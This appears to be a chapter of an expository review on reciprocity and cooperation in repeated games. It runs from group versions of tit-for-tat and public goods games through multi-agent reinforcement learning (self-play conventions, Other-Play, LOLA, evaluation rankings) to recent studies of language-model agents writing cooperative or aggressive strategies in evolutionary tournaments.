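The multiplier m is larger than 1 but smaller than n, so each contribution benefits the group but returns less to the contributor than the point she gave. In a group of five with m = 3, each contribution returns 0.6 to every member. If all five contribute, they earn 2 each. If one of them stops contributing, she earns 2.4 and the other four earn 1.4 each. If nobody contributes, everyone earns 0.

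In *Relatedness and the evolution of cooperative institutions*, Boyd and Schonmann (2019) describe the usual way to extend tit-for-tat (TFT) to this game. A player cooperates in the first round, and in each later round cooperates if and only if at least θ of the other n − 1 players cooperated in the previous round. With two players and θ = 1, this is ordinary TFT.

In a pair, TFT's retaliation hits only the player who defected, but withholding a contribution in a group costs every other member the same amount. Suppose a group of five uses the strictest rule, θ = 4, and one player defects by mistake. In the next round, the other four all defect, so each of them loses contributions from three players who had done nothing wrong. The player who made the mistake has just seen four others cooperate, so she contributes and earns −0.4. Every player has now seen someone else defect, so all five defect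 from then on, whereas two TFT players would have alternated between cooperating and defecting. A single further mistake can't restore cooperation, because each player would need to see four others cooperate at once.

Larger groups also make more mistakes. With 1 per cent noise, the chance that nobody makes a mistake in a given round is 0.99ⁿ.

| Players | Error-free round | Average round of the first mistake | Ten error-free rounds |
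|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.98 | 50 | 82% |
| 10 | 0.90 | 10 | 37% |
| 50 | 0.61 | 2.5 | 0.7% |

A lower threshold lets cooperation survive mistakes, but also deliberate defection. If everyone in the group of five uses θ = 3, one player can defect in every round and earn 2.4 instead of 2, because each of the others still sees three cooperators. The four contributors then have a reason to continue, since a second defection would make everyone stop cooperating, so the group can settle into an equilibrium in which four members contribute and one defects.

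### Gentler rules for groups

Other two-player strategies also have group versions. *Evolutionary performance of zero-determinant strategies in multiplayer games* describes extortionate and generous strategies for the public goods game, along with proportional TFT. A proportional TFT player cooperates with a probability equal to the share of the other players who cooperated in the previous round.

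In a group of ten proportional TFT players, after a single mistake each of the other nine defects with probability 1/9, so on average one of them defects. If there are no further mistakes, the group returns to full cooperation with probability 9/10 and otherwise ends in full defection. The gentler response also deters defection less, because one defector makes each other member only slightly more likely to defect.

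*Evolution of All-or-None Strategies in Repeated Public Goods Dilemmas* examines a group version of win-stay, lose-shift. An All-or-None player cooperates if everyone made the same move in the previous round, and defects otherwise. After one mistake, the whole group defects once and then resumes cooperation. The group therefore tries to cooperate only after an error-free round. If each player errs 1 per cent of the time, this happens in about 90 per cent of rounds with ten players and 61 per cent with 50.

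The table shows what a player earns by always defecting when everyone else in her group uses a given rule. The payoffs are for m = 3, ten expected rounds and no mistakes. Cooperating throughout would earn her 20.

| Rule used by the others | Defector's total, group of 10 | Defector's total, group of 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Strict threshold (θ = n − 1) | 2.7 | 2.9 |
| Proportional TFT | 13.5 | 24.8 |
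| All-or-None | 14.2 | 15.5 |

A player facing proportional TFT does better by defecting in groups of 22 or more, although longer matches would raise that limit. The strict threshold deters defection in groups of every size, but cooperation doesn't recover after a mistake. All-or-None deters defection less strongly, though still enough in both groups, and it recovers from mistakes. In a group of 50, however, ordinary errors disrupt cooperation in nearly two-fifths of its rounds.

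In simulations, cooperation tends to fall as the number of players in each game grows. In *Evolutionary performance of zero-determinant strategies in multiplayer games*, small groups favoured generous strategies and high levels of cooperation, while larger groups favoured selfish strategies such as ALLD. *Small groups and long memories promote cooperation* also links larger groups to worse prospects for cooperation, but notes that a larger total population tends to help, at least in two-player games.

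### How reciprocity starts in a large group

Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson argued in 1988 that reciprocity is unlikely to evolve in large groups. The strict threshold rule shows why. Suppose a share x of the population uses it, the rest play ALLD, and groups form at random. With m = 3 and ten expected rounds, a reciprocator loses 1 − 3/n by contributing in the first round. She gains 18 points from the later rounds, but only if all n − 1 other members are reciprocators too. Reciprocators therefore outscore defectors when

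18xⁿ⁻¹ > 1 − 3/n.

They need a share of 39 per cent in groups of five, 70 per cent in groups of ten and 94 per cent in groups of 50. TFT needs only 6 per cent in the two-player game with the usual payoffs.

Clustering among reciprocators made it much easier for TFT to get started in two-player games. Boyd and Richerson found that it helped little in large groups, but Boyd has since concluded that their calculation was inadequate. They had assumed that each of the other members of a reciprocator's group was a reciprocator with the same probability r, independently of the rest. Real clusters form because people stay near their relatives, so reciprocators tend to be together in large numbers or not at all.

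The way reciprocators are distributed among groups matters because cooperation depends on reaching a threshold. Suppose reciprocators make up 10 per cent of the other members in a reciprocator's group on average. Nearly every such group might have about 10 per cent, or one reciprocator in ten might belong to a group made up entirely of reciprocators. Only the second arrangement gives groups a realistic chance of reaching a high threshold. In a group of 50 where at least half of the others must cooperate, the chance of success is below one in a trillion if the other members' types are assumed to be independent. It is about 1 in 500 under Boyd and Schonmann's approximation for populations where few people move between groups.

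Their approximation gives (1 − t)^((1 − r)/r) as the chance that at least a share t of the others are reciprocators. A rare reciprocator gains if this chance, multiplied by the benefit of lasting cooperation, exceeds the payoff it loses by trying. The table shows the minimum ratio of that benefit to that loss.

| Share of others who must cooperate | r = 0.1 | r = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.6 | 1.1 |
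| 25% | 13 | 1.3 |
| 50% | 512 | 2 |
| 90% | 1 billion | 10 |

Schonmann and Boyd had drawn the same conclusion in *A simple rule for the evolution of contingent cooperation in large groups* (2016). Cooperation can get started with modest relatedness if the rule requires only a small fraction of the group to cooperate, but it needs high relatedness if the rule requires nearly everyone to. This weakens the 1988 argument, but the problem remains because a threshold low enough to get cooperation started also lets many members stop contributing later without triggering retaliation.

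Group size can matter even when cooperation doesn't depend on repeated play. *Integrating upstream and downstream reciprocity stabilizes cooperator-defector coexistence* (2025) models players who pass on help they have received and use reputation to decide whom to help. The equilibrium share of these players falls as groups get larger.

### Aiming the retaliation

Players can punish a defector without hurting cooperators if they have some way to do it other than withholding contributions from everyone. *Think global, act local* (Hauser, Hendriks and colleagues, 2016) tested this with groups averaging 39 people. After each round of a public goods game, participants played a prisoner's dilemma with each of their two neighbours in a circle. They cooperated less with neighbours who had contributed little, and low contributors gave more in later rounds if both neighbours had defected against them.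 The pairwise games let people retaliate against one person at a time, as TFT does, while the group continued to contribute.

A group can also expel defectors. *Cooperation in a Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma with Ostracism* (1989) models groups in which expelling someone also hurts the remaining members, because they prefer not to lose members. This makes the threat of expulsion less believable, but in the model it can still sustain cooperation, even when the players know which round is the last.

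Individual punishment has a similar difficulty, because a contributor who punishes others earns less than one who leaves the punishing to someone else. Boyd, Gintis and colleagues (2003) point out in *The evolution of altruistic punishment* that this disadvantage is small when defectors are rare, because there is hardly anyone to punish. A contributor's disadvantage compared with a defector doesn't shrink as defectors become rare. But their argument concerns punishment of defectors, and in García and Traulsen's models, cooperation collapsed when players could punish anyone, including contributors.

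## AI systems trained and ranked against other AI systems

In multi-agent reinforcement learning, several programs learn by trial and error in the same game. Each program shifts towards the moves that score highest given what the others do, so training tends to produce a best response to the training partners. In self-play, a common form of this training used for the poker program Pluribus, the partners are copies of the program being trained. A program trained this way can come to rely on patterns of play that no independently trained partner shares.

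### Conventions that only copies share

*"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the problem with a game in which two players each pull one of ten levers without communicating. If they choose the same lever, they score 1 point for any of nine levers and 0.9 for the tenth. If they choose different levers, they score nothing. Programs trained by self-play settle on one of the 1-point levers, but which one depends on chance in the training run. Two programs from separate runs match only one time in nine, for an average score of 0.11. They would do much better with the 0.9 lever, the only one that stands out, but self-play never leads them to it.

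Cross-play measures this kind of failure. Researchers train the same method S times from different random starting points and pair programs from different runs. If J(i, j) is the average score when a program from run i plays with one from run j, then

average self-play score = (sum of all J(i, i))/S,

average cross-play score = (sum of all J(i, j) with i ≠ j)/(S(S − 1)).

A large gap between the two means that the programs depend on conventions from their own training run.

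Hu and colleagues compared how programs play with familiar and unfamiliar partners in Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own and have to exchange hints. A leading program of the time averaged 23.97 out of 25 with its training partner and 2.52 with partners from other training runs. In one pair, a hint about a certain colour meant "discard your first card" to the program that gave it and "play your second card" to the one that received it.

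The remedy, Other-Play, shuffles interchangeable labels, such as card colors, separately for each copy during training. One copy's red cards may be the other's blue ones, so the two can't build a convention on red. Other-Play raised the cross-play score from 2.52 to 15.32, and to 22.07 when the programs also had to learn to predict which cards were playable.

In *High Entropy Regularization Leads to Symmetry-Equivariant Policies in Dec-POMDPs* (2025), Forkel, Ruhdorfer and colleagues nearly closed the gap without telling the programs which labels were interchangeable. They gave a standard learning method a larger bonus for varying its moves during training. Afterwards, each program always played its most likely move. The table shows the average Hanabi scores.

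| Players | Small bonus, self-play | Small bonus, cross-play | Large bonus, self-play | Large bonus, cross-play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 24.51 | 15.45 | 24.48 | 24.45 |
| 3 | 24.76 | 3.57 | 24.48 | 24.28 |
| 4 | 24.59 | 0.31 | 24.34 | 24.10 |
| 5 | 24.09 | 0.32 | 23.32 | 21.27 |

With the small bonus, self-play scores hardly change as the number of players grows, but cross-play scores fall almost to zero because each extra player was trained separately and follows different conventions.

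A small game from the same paper shows why randomness helps. Two players each choose one of three actions. The pair scores 2 if both choose the first or both choose the second, −2 if one chooses the first and the other the second, and 1 if either chooses the third. Against a partner who picks at random, the first and second actions each average 1/3 point, while the third always scores 1. Programs that train with sufficiently random partners therefore learn the third action in every run.

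The method fails when cooperation needs a reliable partner. In Yokai, a game researchers proposed as an alternative to Hanabi, the gap closed only when the bonus was so large that the programs could no longer learn to play well.

Programs that avoid arbitrary conventions can still fail to coordinate if nothing in the game stands out. *Grounded Joint-Attention Other-Play for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Benintendi, Ruhdorfer and colleagues, 2026) uses a game in which two players must pick the same card out of five. Other-Play stops a program from always picking green, but it gives the pair no way to choose among the five. The paper's method shows each program where its partner is directing its attention, so the two can converge on a card during the game. It had the highest cross-play scores in all three test games. But it works only if strangers' programs share their attention in a form that others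 can read, so their designers must agree on that form.

### Tests with unfamiliar partners

Cross-play is a mild test because the partners, though trained separately, all learned by the same method. *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?* (Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues, 2026) tested whether differences in programming would stop such partners from coordinating. The team wrote 22 versions of Other-Play and kept the 11 that learned the game Yokai well enough. Programs averaged 4.89 with partners from the same version and 4.85 with partners from other versions, a difference well within the margin of error. This is encouraging for designers who have agreed on a method, though the test covered only Other-Play in one game.

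Scores fall when a program plays with partners from outside its own training. *Off-Belief Learning* (2021) reports that in three-player Hanabi, Other-Play programs averaged 23.98 in self-play, 17.36 in cross-play and 12.18 with Clone Bot, a program trained to imitate human players. A method designed to avoid conventions scored 20.41 in cross-play but only 13.10 with Clone Bot. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Evolving Games* (2025) therefore also tests each program with 40 partners trained by four ordinary self-play methods.

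Hu and colleagues also had twenty members of a board game club each play one game with an Other-Play program and one with a self-play program. The players averaged 15.75 points with the Other-Play program and 9.15 with the self-play program, although the self-play program averaged 23.99 with its own training partner.

Language models can rely on conventions that their partners don't share, even though they don't train on the particular game. In *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents*, Hayler, Chirra and colleagues (2026) paired models from different companies in a game where Alice sees either a cat or a dog and Bob has to guess which. A correct guess earns the pair 10 points and a wrong one loses 10. Alice can switch a light on or off without losing points, or give up 5 points to show Bob the animal, which guarantees a total of 5. Pairs of different models averaged well below 5. In one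 game, Gemini 3 Pro used the light to mean "cat", while GPT-5.2 treated "dog" as its natural meaning.

The models did worse when told that they were playing with a copy of themselves. As Alice, GPT-5.2 then showed Bob the animal in only about 5 per cent of cases, down from about 75 per cent. Otherwise it switched the light on regardless of which animal it saw, which gave Bob no information. More capable models weren't reliably better, and the newer GPT-5.6 Sol showed Bob the animal far less often than GPT-5.2. A short shared instruction to avoid arbitrary conventions led the models to take the safe 5 points consistently. But in games where the players had time to develop a convention, the same instruction made them too cautious to do so.

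In all of these games, the partners share a single score. Melting Pot, a test suite from DeepMind, also covers games in which the players' interests conflict. A group of agents trains together, and the testers then mix some of them with agents from a separate population that they did not meet in training. The trained agents are the majority in some tests and a minority in others, which matters for the same reason that tit-for-tat (TFT) needs a minimum share among defectors. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2025) describes the Concordia contest, which tests language-model agents with partly conflicting interests in unfamiliar situations.

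### Why independent learners defect

Self-play has a different problem in the iterated prisoner's dilemma. Here the copies learn to defect.

At the start of training, the learners' moves are close to random, so one player's next move hardly depends on what the other just did. Against an opponent who cooperates half the time regardless, cooperation averages 1.5 points a round and defection averages 3. Both learners therefore shift towards defection. Once both nearly always defect, neither can gain by cooperating more often on its own. In *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017) found that learners of this kind usually ended in mutual defection. Each learner updates as if the other were fixed, without accounting for how its own behaviour affects what the other learns.

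A simplified donation game shows what difference this makes. Suppose cooperating costs a player 1 point and gives the other player 3. B cooperates in a share y of the rounds, whatever A does. A returns each cooperative move with probability r and never cooperates after a defection. In a long match, the average payoffs are

A: y(3 − r), B: y(3r − 1).

A gains by lowering r, because she loses a point for each favour she returns. B gains by cooperating more only while r is above 1/3. If each player keeps adjusting in whichever direction raises their own payoff, r falls below 1/3, B stops cooperating and both end up with 0.

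Foerster and colleagues' method, known as LOLA, has each learner aim for the payoff it would get after the other's next learning step. A's strategy, written as a list of numbers θ₁, then changes by

δ∇₁V₁ + δη(∇₂V₁)ᵀ∇₁∇₂V₂.

V₁ and V₂ are the expected payoffs of A and B, and ∇₁ and ∇₂ are the rates at which a payoff changes as A's or B's strategy changes, respectively. δ is the size of A's learning step, and η is the step size she assumes for B. The first term is ordinary learning. The second combines how much a change in B's strategy would help A with how much A can influence the direction of B's learning.

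In the example, the first term lowers r at a rate proportional to y, and the second raises it at a rate proportional to 3η(3 − r). If η is 1, the second effect is always stronger, so A raises r to 1, B learns to cooperate in every round, and both earn 2.

If η is close to 0, the second term hardly matters. *Learning in two-player games between transparent opponents* (2020) found the same in a version of the prisoner's dilemma where players can see each other's strategies. LOLA learners always defected when η was very small. Mutual cooperation became almost certain when η was about three times the actual learning step.

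In the iterated prisoner's dilemma, Foerster et al. found that two LOLA learners usually arrive at TFT. Nobody had programmed them to reciprocate.

### When only some learners look ahead

LOLA also earned more than an ordinary learner when the two played each other, so an ordinary learner has a reason to switch to LOLA. Foerster and colleagues found that looking another step ahead to exploit LOLA brought no further gain. LOLA had the highest average payoff in their round-robin tournament of learning methods, but that result depends on the entrants, as TFT's did in Axelrod's tournaments.

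A learner who looks further ahead can exploit an ordinary one. In the donation example, A could keep r just above 1/3. B would still learn to cooperate in every round, but A would average nearly 2.67 points and B almost nothing. This is the kind of extortion Press and Dyson described, except that here A exploits B's learning rule.

Two LOLA learners also model each other incorrectly, since each treats the other as an ordinary learner. *COLA* (2022) calls the resulting behaviour "arrogant", because each learner acts as if it can influence the other without having to adapt in return.

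Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, trained programs to cooperate without building a model of the opponent's learning into the learning rule. The programs played another learner in half of their 100-round matches and fixed strategies with randomly chosen probabilities of cooperating in the other half. They were not given the opponent's type, so they learned to infer it from the moves and adapt during the match. Programs trained in this mixed population ended up cooperating with each other.

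Programs that trained only against another learner ended in mutual defection, and so did programs that were told at the start who their opponent was.

Weis and colleagues traced the result to extortion. When they stopped training a program that adapted during matches and trained a new one against it, the new program learned to extort it. They then trained two of these extortioners against each other, and the pair moved towards cooperation. Unlike Press and Dyson's extortioners, whose strategies are fixed, these programs adapted to each other's attempts at extortion, both within matches and during training. The experiments covered only two-player matches.

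Another successor to LOLA, Advantage Alignment, also works with more than two players. *Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* (2026) gives its rule, which replaces the usual measure of how good player i's action was at time t with

Aᵢ(t) + βγ Σⱼ [Σₖ γᵗ⁻ᵏAᵢ(k)] Aⱼ(t).

Aᵢ(t) is the action's advantage, or how much better it is for player i than her average action in that situation. The inner sum covers all earlier times k, and the outer sum covers all other players j. The factor γ discounts over time, and β sets the weight of the extra term. The rule favours actions that help the others when the game has gone better than expected for player i so far, and actions that hurt them when it has gone worse. This is reciprocity, but the inner sum doesn't record who caused a good or bad result. In a large group, the rule can therefore lead a player to retaliate against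 players who had cooperated, much as the group versions of TFT do.

### Rankings that depend on the field

Even after training ends, a strategy's rank still depends on the other entrants. In a tournament between rock, paper and scissors, each entry wins one match and loses one, so all three tie. The table shows the scores if someone enters a second copy of scissors, with 1 point for a win and −1 for a loss.

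| Entry | Against rock | Against paper | Against the two scissors | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | 0 | −1 | +2 | +1 |
| Paper | +1 | 0 | −2 | −1 |
| Each scissors | −1 | +1 | 0 | 0 |

Rock now comes first and paper last, although no entry has become better or worse at the game. *Active Evaluation of General Agents* (2026) notes that copies can also distort Elo ratings, which are used in chess.

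David Balduzzi and colleagues proposed a correction called Nash averaging in *Re-evaluating Evaluation* (2018). It treats the table of results as a game in which two players each choose an entry and receive their entry's result against the other's. An entry's rating is its average result against the equilibrium mix of entries in that game. Here the mix is a third rock, a third paper and a third scissors, with the two copies of scissors sharing their third. All four entries average 0 against this mix, so they tie again.

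The one-third probability of playing scissors can be split between the copies in any proportion, so the game has many equilibria. Nash averaging picks the most even one. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023) proves that this choice is unique in two-player zero-sum games, because any mixture of two equilibria in such a game is also an equilibrium.

One drawback of removing the effect of copies is that an entry that beats all the others, even narrowly, receives all the weight, so the others' ratings depend only on how badly they lose to it. Balduzzi and colleagues also acknowledge that the method takes control away from the user, who may have good reason to disagree with the weights. For example, if half of the opponents an entry will actually meet play scissors, the second copy of scissors is useful information, and rock should rank first. The method also corrects only for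 redundant entries, so a strategy that is really new can still change all the ratings.

Nash averaging doesn't extend easily to the iterated prisoner's dilemma, which isn't zero-sum and has many equilibria with different payoffs. According to *Deviation Ratings* (2025), an earlier extension to games with any number of players and any payoffs couldn't guarantee that adding copies of an entry would leave the ratings unchanged. Deviation ratings restore this guarantee by using a looser kind of equilibrium, in which a mediator draws a combination of strategies and no player would gain by committing to a fixed strategy beforehand. An entry's rating is what a player would gain or lose by switching to it. Under this rating, the 100 extra clones that Slany and Kienreich wanted to enter in 2004 would have counted as one, but the rating no longer shows how many points an entry would earn in any actual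 field.

Alpha-rank, a method from 2019, instead ranks strategies by the share of time that an evolving population with rare mutations spends playing each one, as in the earlier calculation for ALLC, ALLD and TFT. It works for any number of players and handles cycles such as rock-paper-scissors without choosing an equilibrium. But adding a copy of a strategy can still change the ranking. With strong selection and two copies of scissors, a population of paper players is twice as likely to produce a mutant that can replace it. Rock therefore ranks first again, with 40 per cent of the population's time, compared with 20 per cent for each of the other three entries.

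*Active Evaluation of General Agents* also considers Ranked Pairs, a method from voting theory. Each task acts as a voter that ranks the agents, and the method accepts the largest pairwise majorities first, skipping any that would create a cycle. Adding copies of an agent doesn't change which agent comes first, at least when every task supplies a complete ranking. The method uses only each task's ordering of the agents, so a narrow win on a task has the same effect as an overwhelming one.

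## Language-model agents in mixed populations

People can tell a language model how to treat others, so a population of AI agents may contain cooperative and aggressive copies of the same model. Since 2024, researchers have tested such populations in the iterated prisoner's dilemma and related games, usually letting agents with higher payoffs spread. Aggressive agents generally declined in two-player matches without mistakes. They did much better when moves were noisy or when many agents played together in one game.

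### Choosing moves or writing strategies

These experiments have two main designs. In one, the model reads the rules and the moves so far, then chooses its next move. In the other, the model writes a complete strategy before the match, and a computer runs that strategy as code without consulting the model again.

*Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games* (2026) used the first design with DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, a small model that writes out its reasoning before answering. The model played 30-round matches against ALLC, ALLD, tit-for-tat (TFT), Grim and a random player. The prompt gave the payoffs and the last ten rounds, but not the name of the game or the opponent's strategy. After each sentence of the model's reasoning, the researchers checked which opponent it would name and which move it would make.

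In almost half of the rounds against TFT, the model named the wrong opponent. In 94.6 per cent of those cases, it had correctly identified TFT earlier in its reasoning. As mutual defections filled the visible history, it increasingly mistook TFT for ALLD and kept defecting. Ten rounds of mutual defection are consistent with either opponent, but a single cooperative move would have told them apart, because TFT would have cooperated in the next round.

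In *Will Systems of LLM Agents Cooperate*, Willis, Du and colleagues (2025) had models write strategies as code instead of choosing each move, partly because earlier research had found that models choosing each move could fail to notice even an opponent that copied their moves. A written strategy can include code for detecting such patterns, and people can inspect it before using it. It also needs only a few requests to the model, however long the match. But it can't respond sensibly to situations its code doesn't cover. The players in these experiments couldn't read each other's code.

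### Three attitudes in a population of twelve

Willis and colleagues tested OpenAI's ChatGPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Each model wrote descriptions of 25 strategies for each of three attitudes: aggressive, cooperative and neutral. ChatGPT-4o then turned all the descriptions, including Claude's, into code. The researchers repeated the process with three styles of prompt.

- **Default** describes the game directly.
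- **Prose** presents it as a real-world situation, such as a trade negotiation, and then asks the model to adapt its plan to the game.
- **Refine** asks the model to criticise and rewrite its Default strategy.

The 75 strategies from each model and prompt first played a round robin, with 1,000 rounds per match and the usual payoffs. The cooperative and neutral strategies mostly opened by cooperating and then played much like TFT. The aggressive ones typically opened by defecting.

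The researchers then ran a Moran process with 12 players. Each player had an attitude and, for every match, drew one of the 25 strategies for that attitude at random. The process, which favours players with higher total payoffs, continued until all 12 had the same attitude.

If attitude made no difference to payoffs, each attitude's share of wins would match its starting share of the population. With four players of each of the three attitudes at the start, aggression would then win a third of the runs, but without noise it won only 4 to 19 per cent, depending on the model and prompt. With eight aggressive players and two of each other kind, it would win 67 per cent, but it won 35 to 66 per cent.

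The 66 per cent came from ChatGPT-4o with the Default prompt. The table shows the average payoffs per round behind it.

| Attitude | Against aggressive | Against cooperative | Against neutral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aggressive | 1.81 | 2.09 | 2.26 |
| Cooperative | 1.55 | 3.00 | 2.99 |

With eight aggressive players in the population, each of them meets seven others of its kind, two cooperative players and two neutral ones. Its total is

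7 × 1.81 + 2 × 2.09 + 2 × 2.26 = 21.37.

A cooperative player's total is

8 × 1.55 + 1 × 3.00 + 2 × 2.99 = 21.38.

The population therefore started almost exactly where the two attitudes earn the same, so aggression unsurprisingly won about as often as expected by chance. Aggression earns more than cooperation when the share of aggressive players is above this point, and less below it. TFT and ALLD have the same kind of threshold.

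### Newer models and noisy matches

In May, Zúñiga Bolívar (2026) repeated the experiment with Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4 Mini and two Google models, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro. An August study, *Not a Monolith* (Zúñiga Bolívar, 2026), tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, Qwen3-Max, Kimi K2.5 and GLM-5.1, each from a different Chinese laboratory. Each study combined its four models with the three prompt styles, giving 12 combinations, and ran every Moran process 500 times. In the noisy matches, each move had a 10 per cent chance of flipping.

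The table shows how often aggression won, averaged over the 12 combinations, with the range in brackets.

| Aggressive players at the start | Noise | May study | August study |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 of 12 (33%) | None | 13% (2–27%) | 13% (1–23%) |
| 4 of 12 (33%) | 10% | 29% (14–40%) | 35% (25–44%) |
| 8 of 12 (67%) | None | 42% (12–65%) | 42% (17–70%) |
| 8 of 12 (67%) | 10% | 65% (52–77%) | 68% (55–80%) |

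From equal shares without noise, cooperation was the most common end state in 10 of the 12 combinations in the May study and 6 of 12 in the August study. The difference means little, because the most common end state in all the other combinations was neutral, and neutral strategies behave much like cooperative ones. With Claude Sonnet 4.6 and the Default prompt, populations ended up cooperative in 49 per cent of runs and neutral in 49 per cent. When a second model recoded about a tenth of the Chinese models' strategies, the August count rose from 6 to 9, but aggression's share of wins hardly changed. The result for aggression is firmer, as its share of wins was below its starting share of one third in all 24 combinations.

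Noise removed most of this disadvantage. In the May study, with an aggressive majority and noise, aggression won 52 to 77 per cent of runs. In nine of the 12 combinations, this was below its starting share of 67 per cent. Gemini 2.5 Flash was the clearest exception, with 77 per cent for Prose and 73 per cent for Refine.

Mistakes are especially damaging to strategies that resemble TFT. In the 2025 study, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's cooperative Default strategies averaged 2.99 points against each other without noise and 2.07 with it. Two TFT players would average 2.25 with noise. The Prose prompt raised the model's average with noise to 2.51. Willis and colleagues suggest that a real-world description helped the model allow for accidental defections.

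With equal shares, no noise and the Default prompt, aggression won an average of 5 per cent of runs in both groups, but its win rate differed between models from the same country. It won 9 per cent of runs for DeepSeek, 8 for GLM, 2 for Kimi and 1 for Qwen. In the May study, it won 14 per cent for Gemini 3.1 Pro and about 2 per cent for each of the other three models.

Some of the differences in the May study could come from how the strategies were coded rather than from the strategies themselves. Zúñiga Bolívar describes the study's protocol as identical to the original, but each company's model coded its own strategies, whereas ChatGPT-4o had coded all of them in 2025. The August study again used a single model, GPT-5.4 Mini, to code all the strategies.

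### Refining the strategies

Asking a model to criticise and rewrite its strategies reduced the advantage of cooperative strategies. The May study measured that advantage by dividing the average payoff of aggressive strategies by that of cooperative ones, so a ratio of 1 means the two do equally well. The last two columns show how often aggressive strategies won when they started in the majority and there was no noise.

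| Model | Ratio, Default | Ratio, Refine | Aggression wins, Default | Aggression wins, Refine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.605 | 0.913 | 12% | 59% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.514 | 0.816 | 24% | 56% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.809 | 0.925 | 36% | 62% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 0.454 | 0.577 | 22% | 28% |

The ratio also rose for all four Chinese models. Willis and colleagues had found the same pattern in 2025. They and Zúñiga Bolívar both warn that prompts meant to improve strategies could make aggressive populations more likely.

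However, the refined aggressive strategies did better largely because they cooperated more. When two of Claude Sonnet 4.6's aggressive strategies played each other, they averaged 1.00 point each per round with the Default prompt and 2.43 after refinement. A population made up entirely of the refined strategies would therefore earn only about a fifth less than one with full cooperation. For GPT-5.4 Mini, the average rose only from 1.02 to 1.07. How often strategies labelled "aggressive" win is therefore a poor measure of how badly a population does.

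### Other tournaments and a game of reputation

Kenneth Payne and Baptiste Alloui-Cros, in *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* (2025), ran evolutionary tournaments between models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic and varied the chance that a match would end after each round. According to Zúñiga Bolívar, they found Google's models aggressive and OpenAI's cooperative, much as in the May study. They didn't assign attitudes to the models, so the agreement between the two studies suggests that the difference isn't just a response to the word "aggressive" in a prompt. But some caution is needed, because defection is the better choice when matches are short enough.

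In *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, Vallinder and Hughes (2024) found a different ranking. They used the donor game, a version of the donation game in which agents can see how others have recently behaved and help those who have been generous. Over several generations, populations of Claude 3.5 Sonnet agents scored highest, followed by Gemini 1.5 Flash and then GPT-4o.

OpenAI's model came last in this game, while its successor GPT-5.4 Mini was the most cooperative in the May study. The games require different skills, since a TFT player only has to remember what one opponent did to her, while a donor has to judge strangers by how they treated others. The models were also from different generations. When Willis and colleagues tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet and ChatGPT-4o in the prisoner's dilemma, aggression won less often with Claude, at least with the Default prompt, so the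 two studies partly agree for models of the same generation.

### Hundreds of agents in group games

In *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (Willis, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), selfish agents took over. The researchers asked Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini to write strategies that put either the group or the individual first. They collected 512 strategies of each kind from each model for each of three games.

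- **Public goods.** Contributions double, and all members share the result equally.
- **Collective risk.** In each round, everyone receives a benefit if at least half of the group contributes.
- **Common resource.** Players take a little or a lot from a stock that grows back. If everyone takes a lot in the first round, nothing is left.

Games lasted 20 rounds, and players saw only how many others had cooperated in the previous round. The researchers then simulated 512 users, each with a model and an attitude. Users tended to copy others who earned more and occasionally switched model or attitude at random. The table shows the results after 2,000 generations. Welfare is 0 per cent at the lowest possible total payoff and 100 per cent at the highest.

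| Game | Collective attitude, groups of 4 | Collective attitude, groups of 64 | Welfare, groups of 4 | Welfare, groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 40% | 11% | 65% | 4% |
| Collective risk | 18% | 9% | 57% | 23% |
| Common resource | 56% | 19% | 91% | 15% |

This looks inconsistent with the May study, where aggression usually lost. Zúñiga Bolívar suggests that the selection method or population size might explain the difference. The games themselves are at least as likely an explanation, because a TFT-like strategy can't single out a defector in an anonymous group. Random changes also kept bringing selfish agents back, while an attitude that died out in the 12-player Moran process could never return.

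In the public goods game, increasing the group size also increased the net loss from contributing. Contributions doubled whatever the group size, so a player who gave 1 point got back 0.5 in a group of four, for a net loss of 0.5, but only 0.03 in a group of 64, for a net loss of 0.97. Small groups also vary more in their membership, so collective agents sometimes played mostly with other collective agents and did well.

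No model was best in every game. Gemini's selfish strategies cooperated often enough to maintain good welfare in the public goods game. But in the common resource game, groups of 64 with only Gemini's collective strategies reached just half the possible welfare.

Zúñiga Bolívar cites this study as finding that newer models make collective outcomes worse. The paper, presented at a workshop in May 2026, compares three recent models and no older ones, so its results don't support that claim.

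### A target that every player helps to reach

In *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026) had models choose each move in a different collective-risk game. Six players start with 40 units each and contribute 0, 2 or 4 units in each of ten rounds. If their contributions total at least 120 units, each player keeps what they have left. Otherwise, with probability p, they all lose it.

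An equal share of the target is 20 units, which leaves each player with 20. If nobody contributes, each expects to keep 40(1 − p). Reaching the target is therefore better for the group only when p is above one half.

Four of the five models (Qwen3-235B, GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite and Claude Haiku 4.5) contributed about 20 units at every positive level of risk. The fifth, Grok 4.20, usually contributed far more. All except GPT-5.6 Luna also contributed when the risk was zero, which only reduced their own payoff. Telling the models that nothing mattered except their own payoff cut Claude's contribution at zero risk from 20.9 units to 0.3, but Grok's stayed near 37. Even with that instruction, only GPT-5.6 Luna went from contributing little at 10 per cent risk to contributing an equal share at 90 per cent.

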